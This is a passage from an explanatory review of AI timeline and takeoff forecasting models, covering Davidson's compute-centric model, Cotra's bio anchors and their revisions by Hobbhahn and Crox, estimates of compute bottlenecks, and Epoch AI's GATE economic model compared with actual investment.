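Davidson replied that if the tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. That's a reasonable guess, and someone who shares it should accept the original rule. But Davidson also wrote in his report that he expects the stretch from 1% to 20% to be at least about as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%. At his best-guess settings, the code makes the first stretch at most half as wide as the second. This is therefore a fault in the model by Davidson's own standards, though a moderate one. When the critic adjusted the code to match Davidson's stated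 view, the model forecast AGI a little over two years sooner.

Another odd result, which is easier to defend, is that takeoff becomes slower but AGI arrives sooner if the gap widens while the AGI requirement stays at 10³⁶ FLOP. The reviewer of the draft also found this counterintuitive, but it makes sense because a wider gap makes 20% automation easier to reach, so AI starts helping with research earlier.

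Davidson also applied the pattern to the real world, arguing that for a given difficulty of AGI, slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The critic answered that this holds only if nothing else changes along with the gap. Evidence that takeoff will be slow is probably also evidence about the cause. If the cause is that AI can't take over some tasks, those tasks may slow AI research too. When the critic widened the gap to 10⁷, made it harder for progress on one research task to compensate for delays on another, and switched off the option for longer thinking, takeoff became slower and AGI came later.

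Davidson claims in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He had found it difficult to get a longer takeoff from the model without assuming that AGI requires at least 10³⁸ FLOP. But the model assumes that investment keeps growing after wake-up until it reaches a cap. In reality, AI might automate the easy tasks and then run short of good data, and investors might lose interest for a decade. The model has no setting for such a stall, so the absence of one from its results isn't evidence that it won't happen.

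### Chip supply and duplicated research

Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop but thought Davidson's dates were too early. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, he pointed out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. He estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back 20 months while other firms caught up. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035.

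Multiplying the two numbers gives an average delay of eight months, but neither outcome would produce that delay. Running the model twice, with and without the invasion, would be better. The 20 months is also only the time needed to match TSMC's technology. Replacing its output could take longer, while software research would continue on existing chips.

Kannegieter also disputes the model's value for duplicated effort. Davidson raises research input to the power 0.7, so doubling the input makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter notes that the study cited for this exponent estimated it at between 0.02 and 0.13. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the input makes progress only 7% faster. When he reran the web version of the model with that value, the predicted date of full automation moved from 2040 to 2045.

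The five-year shift in the date understates the effect of such a drastic change. Scott Alexander, who also reviewed the model, found that setting the exponent close to zero removes the explosive part of the growth curve altogether.

A commenter questioned whether the exponent should apply to AI. If an assistant lets each researcher work twice as fast, there are no additional researchers to duplicate one another's work. Davidson conceded that his penalty might be too mild, but he thought AI would suffer less from it than people do. The average quality of researchers tends to fall as a field grows, while every copy of an AI is equally good. Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which would help more if duplication were worse. A heavy penalty would then delay AGI but make the jump in research larger when it came, which partly reverses the objection.

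Kannegieter also thought automation would raise GDP by less than Davidson assumed, partly because people who lose their jobs don't all find equally productive ones. Davidson agreed that his GDP assumptions were unrealistic. He didn't expect this to change the results much unless it delayed wake-up, since the share of GDP that people invest in AI matters more than total GDP.

### What a change of settings can reveal

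The commenter who questioned the exponent also repeated Kannegieter's test at other settings. The change added five years in Kannegieter's test, but two with the model's aggressive settings and three with the commenter's own. Because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, the reviewer of the draft wanted Davidson to test each input across the full range of the others, and to test pairs of inputs together.

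Davidson's own tests changed one input at a time. The AGI requirement had the most influence on takeoff speed, followed by the gap and then the penalty for duplicated research. This ranking helps in deciding what to study next, but it covers only inputs already in the model. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. That would still be a weak check, because Davidson had probably chosen some of the inputs to fit those years.

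Alexander suspected that a forecaster who gets a strange date from a model with dozens of inputs may keep revising them until the date looks sensible, which usually means close to what everyone already thinks. Davidson's median of 2043 was close to what people thought in 2023. Alexander didn't accuse Davidson of tuning the model, but he trusted the takeoff estimate more than the date because there was no common opinion for it to match.

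He also noticed that Cotra's revised date of 2040, which she had reached partly because of Davidson's work, was earlier than the date from Davidson's model. That model adds a source of acceleration to hers, so it should have given the earlier date, and at least one of the two needed revising. Growth rates measured since then make both dates look too late.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

The 2023 model has an input for how badly the tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest. Davidson took the method from economic models of automation, and GATE uses the same framework. If AI automates a share *a* of research tasks, and developers can run as many copies as they like, the largest possible speed-up is

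(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is negative and measures how well tasks substitute for one another. Values closer to zero mean weaker bottlenecks. With Davidson's guess of −0.5, automating half of the tasks speeds up research by at most eight times, and automating a fifth of them by less than two. The critic who made takeoff slower and AGI later had used −1.25, which lowers the maximum for half the tasks to 3.5.

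Even after AI can do all the thinking, researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. A standard way to write this is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of cognitive labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is below 1, there is a limit to the pace that extra labour can achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

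| Cognitive labour, compute fixed | Pace of progress at σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | Pace at σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 23.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 |

The two elasticities give nearly the same result for the first tenfold increase in labour, but very different results after that. Epoch AI had argued for a value close to the lower one. A study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, and Epoch thought a value like this would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

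Davidson answered in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He notes that studies of labour and capital usually observe the ratio between them changing by a factor of about two, while this forecast involves changes of many orders of magnitude. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

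A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase how many of these can be run. Davidson answers that this number fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than ten times, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He relies mostly on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit on the speed-up. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware.

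By then Davidson was asking a narrower question than in 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes his later papers, including *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) with Thomas Houlden, as starting from the point where AI has fully automated AI research. That removes the need to guess the effective FLOP gap, but leaves out the period of partial automation that the 2023 model was built to time. Another report that Davidson co-published in 2025 set ρ to zero, which removes the speed limit. He soon decided that zero was probably a bit too high.

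### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity σ from what AI companies buy. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. Their 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a lack of compute wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, provided new ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly.

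They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without help from AI.

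Neither estimate is strong evidence. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the second estimate has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on this ratio, so, as they acknowledge, they in effect assumed that one of their two inputs never changed.

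Tadepalli returned to the tasks that AI can't yet do. Davidson's later models and AI 2027's model of research speed-ups both measure research labour as a single quantity, so in them enough first-year students could replace a leading researcher. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, which makes the bottleneck slightly stronger than in Davidson's 2023 model. At that setting, automating half the tasks speeds up research by at most about six times.

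Even so, an explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, because the share of automated tasks keeps rising and the limit rises with it. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, measuring AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is about 9%, based on engineers' reported gains from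 AI. That is below the threshold, but they find that the gain per point has been increasing.

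## Replacing assumed inputs with measured ones

When Cotra published her report in 2020, researchers could measure only a few of its inputs. Over the next five years, developers trained far larger models, and others recorded what the training cost and how quickly methods improved. Cotra and Marius Hobbhahn revised the compute-based models in 2022, and John Crox did so in 2025. All three moved the forecast date earlier. Measurements explain only part of this change, because all three also changed inputs that nobody had measured.

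### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra now gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Two years earlier she had given 15% for 2036. These were her own estimates rather than results from a new run of the model. The table lists her reasons, with those for an earlier date roughly in her order of importance.

| Reason | Effect on the date | Basis |
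|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Earlier | Argument |
| AI may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Argument |
| A scaled-up language model deserves its own weight | Earlier | Argument |
| Investment and research respond to AI's success | Earlier | Davidson's early work |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Slightly earlier | Observation |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Earlier | Observation |
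| Compute was cheaper in 2020 than she had assumed | Earlier | Measurement |
| Large models need more training data | Later | Measurement |
| Language models had few commercial uses | Later | Observation |

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra pictured transformative AI as able to do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough. For example, if human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist but first built AI that sped up their field tenfold, the remaining work would take them only one year.

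This lower bar also weakened her case for long training horizons, which she had favoured mainly because a transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly. She had seen little evidence that training this ability would take less compute than she had thought, but an AI that writes machine learning code might not need this ability, since there is plenty of code to learn from. She therefore gave significant weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain, with a horizon of one second, whereas her shortest-horizon hypothesis had previously centred on 32 seconds.

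One commenter doubted that automating researchers would speed up AI so much. Two of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters combined fairly simple, known techniques with enormous compute, which suggested that researchers' labour was not the main constraint.

Only two of her reasons use a measurement to correct a number in the model, and their effects roughly cancel. She found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. But experiments published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla results, showed that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, while she had assumed it grew with that number raised to the power 0.8. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. At 20 data points per parameter, a common reading of the new results, the model would need 6 × 10¹⁵, about nine times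 as many.

Some readers couldn't see why a better way of training models should delay AGI. The Chinchilla results mean that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train a smaller model on more data, which reduces the compute needed for any given level of performance. They increase the compute needed only if the model's size is already fixed, and Cotra had fixed it by comparing the model with the brain. Her forecast can therefore move later because of a discovery that helps every real developer, which is a good reason to distrust setting the model's size this way.

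Commenters also questioned the shape of Cotra's new forecast, which implies an almost 4% chance per year of transformative AI arriving between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% per year in the following decade. Cotra answered that spending on training can grow quickly only while it is still small, so progress should slow if the boom ends without transformative AI. One commenter accepted this but replied that she would have to be very sure the slowdown would come around 2040. This seems right, since uncertainty about its timing would make the drop more gradual.

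She says most of the revision came from further thought and conversation, and little from events. One reader asked whether she still expected algorithms to double in efficiency only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested every year. Her reasons for the revision do not include a direct correction to that rate.

### Hobbhahn's reworking

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) corrected Cotra's model by changing as few inputs in her code as he could. He got a median of about 2036 for when developers could afford the necessary compute.

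| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Computing speed of the model compared with the brain | 10 times | About a third |
| Combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Year by which the probability reaches 10% | About 2032 | About 2025 |
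| Median year | About 2052 | About 2036 |
| Year by which the probability reaches 75% | About 2085 | About 2052 |

He argued that language models were improving faster than the image models Cotra had based her estimate on. He also thought she had left out the industry's work on compilers, software libraries and specialised chips, which allows more training on the same hardware budget.

His largest change, though, was to the size of the model, and it rested on a plausible argument about brains rather than a measurement. Brains have to learn from limited experience and run on little energy, and he reasoned that an artificial network without those limits could be smaller. He lowered the model from ten times the brain's speed to a third of it, a reduction of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Under Cotra's formula a smaller model also needs less data, so the training compute falls by about 2.7 orders of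 magnitude, or a factor of 500. At the average pace of her model, that change alone brings the date forward by six or seven years.

Hobbhahn thought his own result was still overconfident because, like Cotra, he had used fixed growth rates instead of distributions. To allow for this and for wars, pandemics and other disruptions, he published a separate personal forecast rather than rebuilding the model. This forecast had a later median, about 2041, and a slightly wider spread.

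The only change he made that pushed his AGI forecast later turned out to be a mistake. He had expected hardware progress to slow, based on the speed of chips at 32-bit precision. But AI developers mostly train with less precise numbers, on circuits designed for them, and chip speed at those lower precisions was improving faster than Moore's Law. By December 2023 his median forecast for AGI was 2030 or earlier, sooner than in even the aggressive version of his model.

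### Crox's update of the takeoff model

In early 2025, Crox had more data to work with because Epoch AI had published measurements of how fast training runs were growing and how fast algorithms were improving. He entered these measurements into the web version of Davidson's model and also changed its estimate of how much compute AGI requires. His results show the effect of each change.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
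|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

To match Epoch's growth rates, he raised the yearly growth in the share of the world's chips used for AI training from 55% to 150%. He also raised the yearly growth in software research inputs (researchers and their computers) from 18% to 140%. He chose 140% because the model turns each doubling of research into 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so multiplying inputs by 2.4 each year triples efficiency (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3), which is the yearly improvement Epoch had found.

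Epoch measured the improvement, and Crox inferred the growth in research that would explain it. If research inputs had grown by only 60% a year, each doubling of inputs would have to yield about 2.3 doublings of efficiency to produce the same improvement. Both versions fit the past equally well, but the second predicts a much faster takeoff once AI is doing the research. Crox kept 1.25 because Epoch's work on the returns to research supported values near it.

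Crox based the lower compute requirement on a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that these systems had used the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute, which gave 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶.

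Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. METR had found that the best systems of the time matched human researchers on some engineering problems when both had about four hours. Crox also offered a check based on salaries. The model weights tasks by their value, so 1% of the tasks of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year is worth a little over $400 a month. He thought researchers would pay at least that for AI tools.

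Doubling the share from 2.5% to 5% lowers the requirement by only about one order of magnitude, a difference AI developers would cover in about a year at the growth rates Epoch measured. The six orders of magnitude are a bigger concern because they are still Davidson's guess.

Crox kept most of the rest of the model, including the rule that converts compute into automated tasks and the assumption that companies use new AI without delay. He then wrote three scenarios, in which he varied the uncertain inputs and allowed for a shortage of money. He calculated that, at the measured pace, leading companies would each be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on training by around 2030.

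| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks AI could do in 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Yearly growth in physical compute | No slowdown | Slows from 4 to 2.5 times | Slows from 4 to 1.5 times |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | About 3 times | About 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2028 | About 2035 |

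Crox's headline date of 2030 is a mean, and these three dates average about 2030. He calculated them in a spreadsheet that leaves out most of the feedback from AI to AI research, because in the updated model that feedback had little effect until the last year before AGI. The aggressive scenario has already failed, because in December 2026 AI still can't do every task that people are paid for.

With Epoch's growth rates alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on the estimate of what AI could do in 2024. Alexander therefore overstates the effect of the measurements when he writes, in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that the model gives 2030 once Crox uses Epoch's numbers.

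### Why the published growth rates differ

Crox reports that effective compute was growing by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with 2.5 in Davidson's model. Alexander, drawing on Crox's work, puts the two rates at 10.7 and 3.6.

The two measured figures, Crox's 12 and Alexander's 10.7, are close. Both use a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic progress, so they differ only on physical compute. Crox uses Epoch's finding that the compute used in training runs grew by 4 to 5 times a year. Alexander gets 3.6 by multiplying the growth in spending, in FLOP per dollar and in the length of training runs. Crox had noticed that Epoch's separate figures didn't multiply to its total. Spending grew 2.6 times a year and hardware improved by 35%, which gives 3.5, but Epoch's direct measurement of compute growth was 4.6. The same mismatch probably explains the gap between 10.7 and 12.

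The two forecast figures are also fairly close on algorithms but differ on physical compute. At Davidson's initial settings, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, and the share of chips used for training by 55%. Together these multiply physical compute by 1.9 a year. Software contributes another factor of about 1.24, and slow improvement in hardware brings the total to roughly 2.5. Alexander's figure includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, so it implies that physical compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

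Both forecasters assumed growth rates that change over time. In Davidson's model, growth in physical compute slows to about 25% a year after 2029, when training reaches its maximum share of chips. In Cotra's, spending rises steeply until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and effective compute grows by an average factor of about 2.6 a year up to 2050. Any single growth rate taken from either model therefore depends on which years it covers.

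Crox describes the measured growth as five times faster than the model's, because 12 is about five times 2.5. At the measured rate, AI would reach a given level in a little over a third of the time, not a fifth, because growing 12 times a year covers 1.08 orders of magnitude annually and growing 2.5 times covers 0.40.

### How one study of image classifiers shaped the forecast

Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress, which she assumed was about 30% a year and Epoch measured at 200%. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but she did not account for training runs getting longer.

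Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched the score of AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. Cotra also had a second-hand summary of an older survey of six fields, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

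She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than in image recognition. Image recognition has a clear score that many researchers can try to improve directly, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, which might also depend on solving several separate problems. She had researched this input least, and her report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, acknowledged that readers might reasonably adjust the figure up or down.

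The argument was sensible but wrong about the direction. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching a 2012 score, while much room for improvement remained at the frontier. According to later research he mentions, measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

The table shows how much each part of the error matters. It divides the distance to AGI, which Alexander describes as about twelve orders of magnitude, by several constant growth rates. Every row except the last uses Cotra's figure of 2.8 times a year for growth in physical compute.

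| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Epoch's rates for algorithms and physical compute | 10.7 | 11.7 |

This table only illustrates the effect of the growth rate. It is not the output of Cotra's or Davidson's model, where growth changes over time and the required compute is a wide distribution. In the table, algorithmic progress accounts for more than eight of the ten years between the first and last rows. Cotra's adjustment accounts for a little under half of those eight-plus years, and the rest comes from her reliance on image classifiers, which were almost the only evidence she had.

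The calculation also suggests that Hobbhahn's remedy would have helped less than he hoped. A distribution covering the halving times in Cotra's sources, from 13 to 36 months, would have given dates between about 17 and 22 years away. That range excludes the 13 years implied by Epoch's rate, a halving time of under eight months. Hobbhahn's own estimate of the halving time, 1.3 to 1.6 years, was also much too long. A distribution would have helped only if it had been wider than the evidence then available supported.

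### What the corrected dates prove

The match between the corrected date of 2030 and current opinion doesn't confirm the date, partly because Cotra's model influenced that opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, has said that he moved his forecast from about 2050 to about 2030 largely by entering his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet.

Alexander had voiced a suspicion about models like Davidson's, and one commenter applied it to Cotra, suggesting that if she had used a correct figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one study suited her purpose. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, in which she found several other ways to shorten the forecast. The revision shows that the model had room for adjustment, but not that she used it to reach a chosen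 date.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the method was at fault, not just one input. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is wrong by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically within a factor of five. It fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to the true value, as the essay argues is the case for the compute required for AGI. Correcting the growth rates can't resolve this objection. Crox's results lend it some support, since he had to lower the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude to bring the central date before 2030.

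The essay also credits much of the recent speed-up to models that do more computation while answering. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter replied that the gain from computation while answering was a one-time gain worth about two years, and small next to the many orders of magnitude from ordinary training. A forecaster still has to decide whether such gains count as algorithmic progress.

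That decision can greatly change the measured rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows by a factor of more than 10 each year, counting only a model's initial training. It then includes an informal estimate from Anthropic that later stages of training improve efficiency by a further factor of 3 each year, which raises the total to more than 30. At that rate, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in about eight years.

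Attempts to measure algorithmic progress directly have produced widely varying estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute in different years, using a common scale of ability. Its estimates of yearly improvement range from 0.1 to 1.6 points on that scale, with a median of about 0.4. Progress is hard to measure partly because researchers can't assign algorithms to models at random. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, some of the gains from their methods will be attributed to compute, and statistical estimates of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimates will be too high if those developers are short of compute.

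*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithms improve at a yearly rate at all. Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, so their measured benefit grows as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything new. In the experiments that Davidson's reviewer cited, the advantage of transformers grew with compute to the power 0.18. Compute for notable models has grown by about 4.1 times a year, and 4.1 to the power 0.18 is 1.29. Transformers alone would look like 29% progress every year, about as much as Cotra had expected from all algorithmic research.

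If this is right, physical compute and algorithmic progress are not separate inputs, and a shortage of money for larger training runs would slow the growth of both. Crox expected compute growth to slow as spending approached its limits, but he assumed only half as much slowing in algorithmic progress, which he included to account for slower growth in the number of researchers. His central scenario would then be too early, even though every growth rate he took from Epoch accurately described the past.

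## Comparing the GATE model's economy with the actual economy

Crox had to guess when AI developers would run short of money for larger training runs. Epoch AI's GATE model instead calculates how much the world should invest in AI by adding AI development to a standard model of economic growth. In its default run, the figure for 2025 is about $25 trillion. That year is over, so readers can compare the figure with actual investment.

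### From dollars to digital workers

*GATE* (2025), the paper that introduces the model, divides it into three modules. The first turns money into effective compute. Research spending improves both chips and software, and the rule for software is

growth rate of software quality = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where S is software quality, which starts at 1 in 2025, and R is yearly research spending. Epoch sets λ at 0.14, so a hundredfold increase in spending would not quite double the pace of progress. The term with φ makes each further improvement harder, and θ fits the formula to a starting growth rate. Another term slows progress to zero as software nears 10,000 times its 2025 quality.

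GATE's starting rate of progress is 70% a year, although Epoch AI measured about 200% a year for language models. Epoch explains in the model's documentation that progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. Cotra made the same adjustment for much the same reason, and it moved her forecast in the wrong direction.

Buying chips quickly is expensive in GATE because chip factories take about two years to build. The default settings multiply the list price by ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ (8x), where x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock of compute.

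| New compute bought in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average price paid, compared with list price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |
| 400% | 205 times |

The second module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do:

share = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) ÷ 5.9

Here C is the size of the largest training run, multiplied by 316 because AI can also run for longer on hard tasks. The share stays at 10% until C reaches 10^30.6 FLOP. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in C and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP, a requirement Epoch took from Cotra's anchors.

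In GATE, "digital workers" run on the compute that isn't used to train AI. A digital worker doing a task 30% of the way up the difficulty scale at first needs the output of one or two H100s, the leading AI chip when Epoch built the model. As training runs grow, that requirement falls by a factor of up to 100,000.

The third module combines digital workers, people and capital to produce the world's output:

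Y = A × N^0.65 × K^0.35

N = (∫₀¹ nᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant. N is total effective labour, which combines the labour nᵢ, human or artificial, on every task i. As in Davidson's model, ρ is negative, so a shortage of labour on some tasks limits how much the others can contribute, which economists call a Baumol effect. The equation implies a ceiling on effective labour for each level of automation, even if digital workers are unlimited.

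| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if people move freely to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if nobody can change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times the human workforce | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 59 | 12 |
| 100% | None | None |

All the decisions belong to a single imaginary investor, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise the sum over time of

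(c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person and η is 1.45, which means that extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. The planner discounts the future by 5% a year. In the default run it also knows from the start how much compute every task will need, and that AI will eventually do them all.

### The default run

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) interpret the results for Epoch. The table combines their figures with the date that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives for the median settings.

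| Point in the run | Result |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI investment of about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output |
| 2027 | World output grows by 23% |
| AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth above 20% a year |
| AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Growth above 30% a year |
| 2034 | AI can do every task |

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. At the other extreme from GATE, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add at most 0.7% to productivity over a decade.

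Potlogea and Ho call the figure for 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell pointed out that it would require a similar rise in output from the average sector, including hand mining and house cleaning. Fradkin doubted that the housing stock or clinical trials could expand so quickly.

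The early surge comes partly from the planner's control of all the world's AI compute. At the default settings, AI starts taking over new tasks once the largest training run reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP. The initial stock of compute can perform that many operations in a year, so the planner could reach that threshold by putting all of it into one run, without buying many chips. Actual developers compete with one another, and each needs much of its compute for customers and experiments.

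GATE's date of 2034 for full automation is much less extreme. With the allowance for longer thinking, full automation requires a training run of about 10³⁴ effective FLOP, compared with a starting value of 5 × 10²⁵. Reaching that size in nine or ten years requires training runs to grow by a factor of seven or eight a year on average. Alexander and Crox report faster growth in the actual industry, by a factor of 10.7 to 12 a year, and extending that trend to the same target would give a date around 2033. GATE's planner spends vastly more than real companies but doesn't reach full automation sooner, because chips become very expensive and software improves very slowly at first.

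The compute requirement for full automation may also be too high. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE counts effective compute from 2025, and Epoch's explanation of the default doesn't include a conversion between the two. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the requirement should be about 240 times lower. At the model's average pace, full automation would then arrive two or three years earlier.

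### Modelled and actual investment

The five largest American technology companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. The GATE model's figure for AI investment is $25 trillion, about 65 times the 2025 amount. The companies' spending is an imperfect measure of AI investment, since it includes other projects and leaves out other companies, but no reasonable correction would bring it near the model's figure. Investing $25 trillion would require most of the world's savings, which are 27% of output.

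Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, gave a slightly lower figure of 20% of world output and called it unrealistic. It also estimated that investment in compute alone might exceed 10% of world output, or about $11 trillion.

The gap is much smaller in chips than in dollars. By the price formula above, spending 29 times as much on compute ($11 trillion instead of $380 billion) buys only 2.7 times as much new compute. The planner pays these prices because reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI after full automation.

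The formula also implies that the last chip the planner buys costs about 12 times as much as the last chip it would buy with $380 billion. Real spending therefore makes sense within the model if investors value an extra chip at about a twelfth of what the planner does. For example, they might think full automation has a 50% chance of happening and expect to keep a sixth of the benefit. Such views are not unusual, so the gap is easier to explain than the ratio of 65 suggests.

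Potlogea and Ho tested whether companies' inability to keep the full benefit could explain the gap. They switched on an optional "R&D wedge", which represents discoveries that also help competitors, and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. This result is poor evidence against the explanation, because the wedge is weak. It divides research spending by 10 before the planner calculates the resulting progress, which lowers expected progress by only 28% because λ is 0.14. If companies kept a tenth of the benefit, the value of extra research to them would fall by 90%. The wedge also leaves the returns to buying chips unchanged.

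The formula for the wedge in both the paper and the documentation is also missing a factor. As printed, it would make an extra dollar of research look more rewarding to the planner.

Doubt about how far automation will go has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and kept the wedge in place. Investment in the first year fell from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still over 40 times what the five companies spent. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or special taxes, worry about the cost of robots, or be slow to take an unfamiliar possibility seriously.

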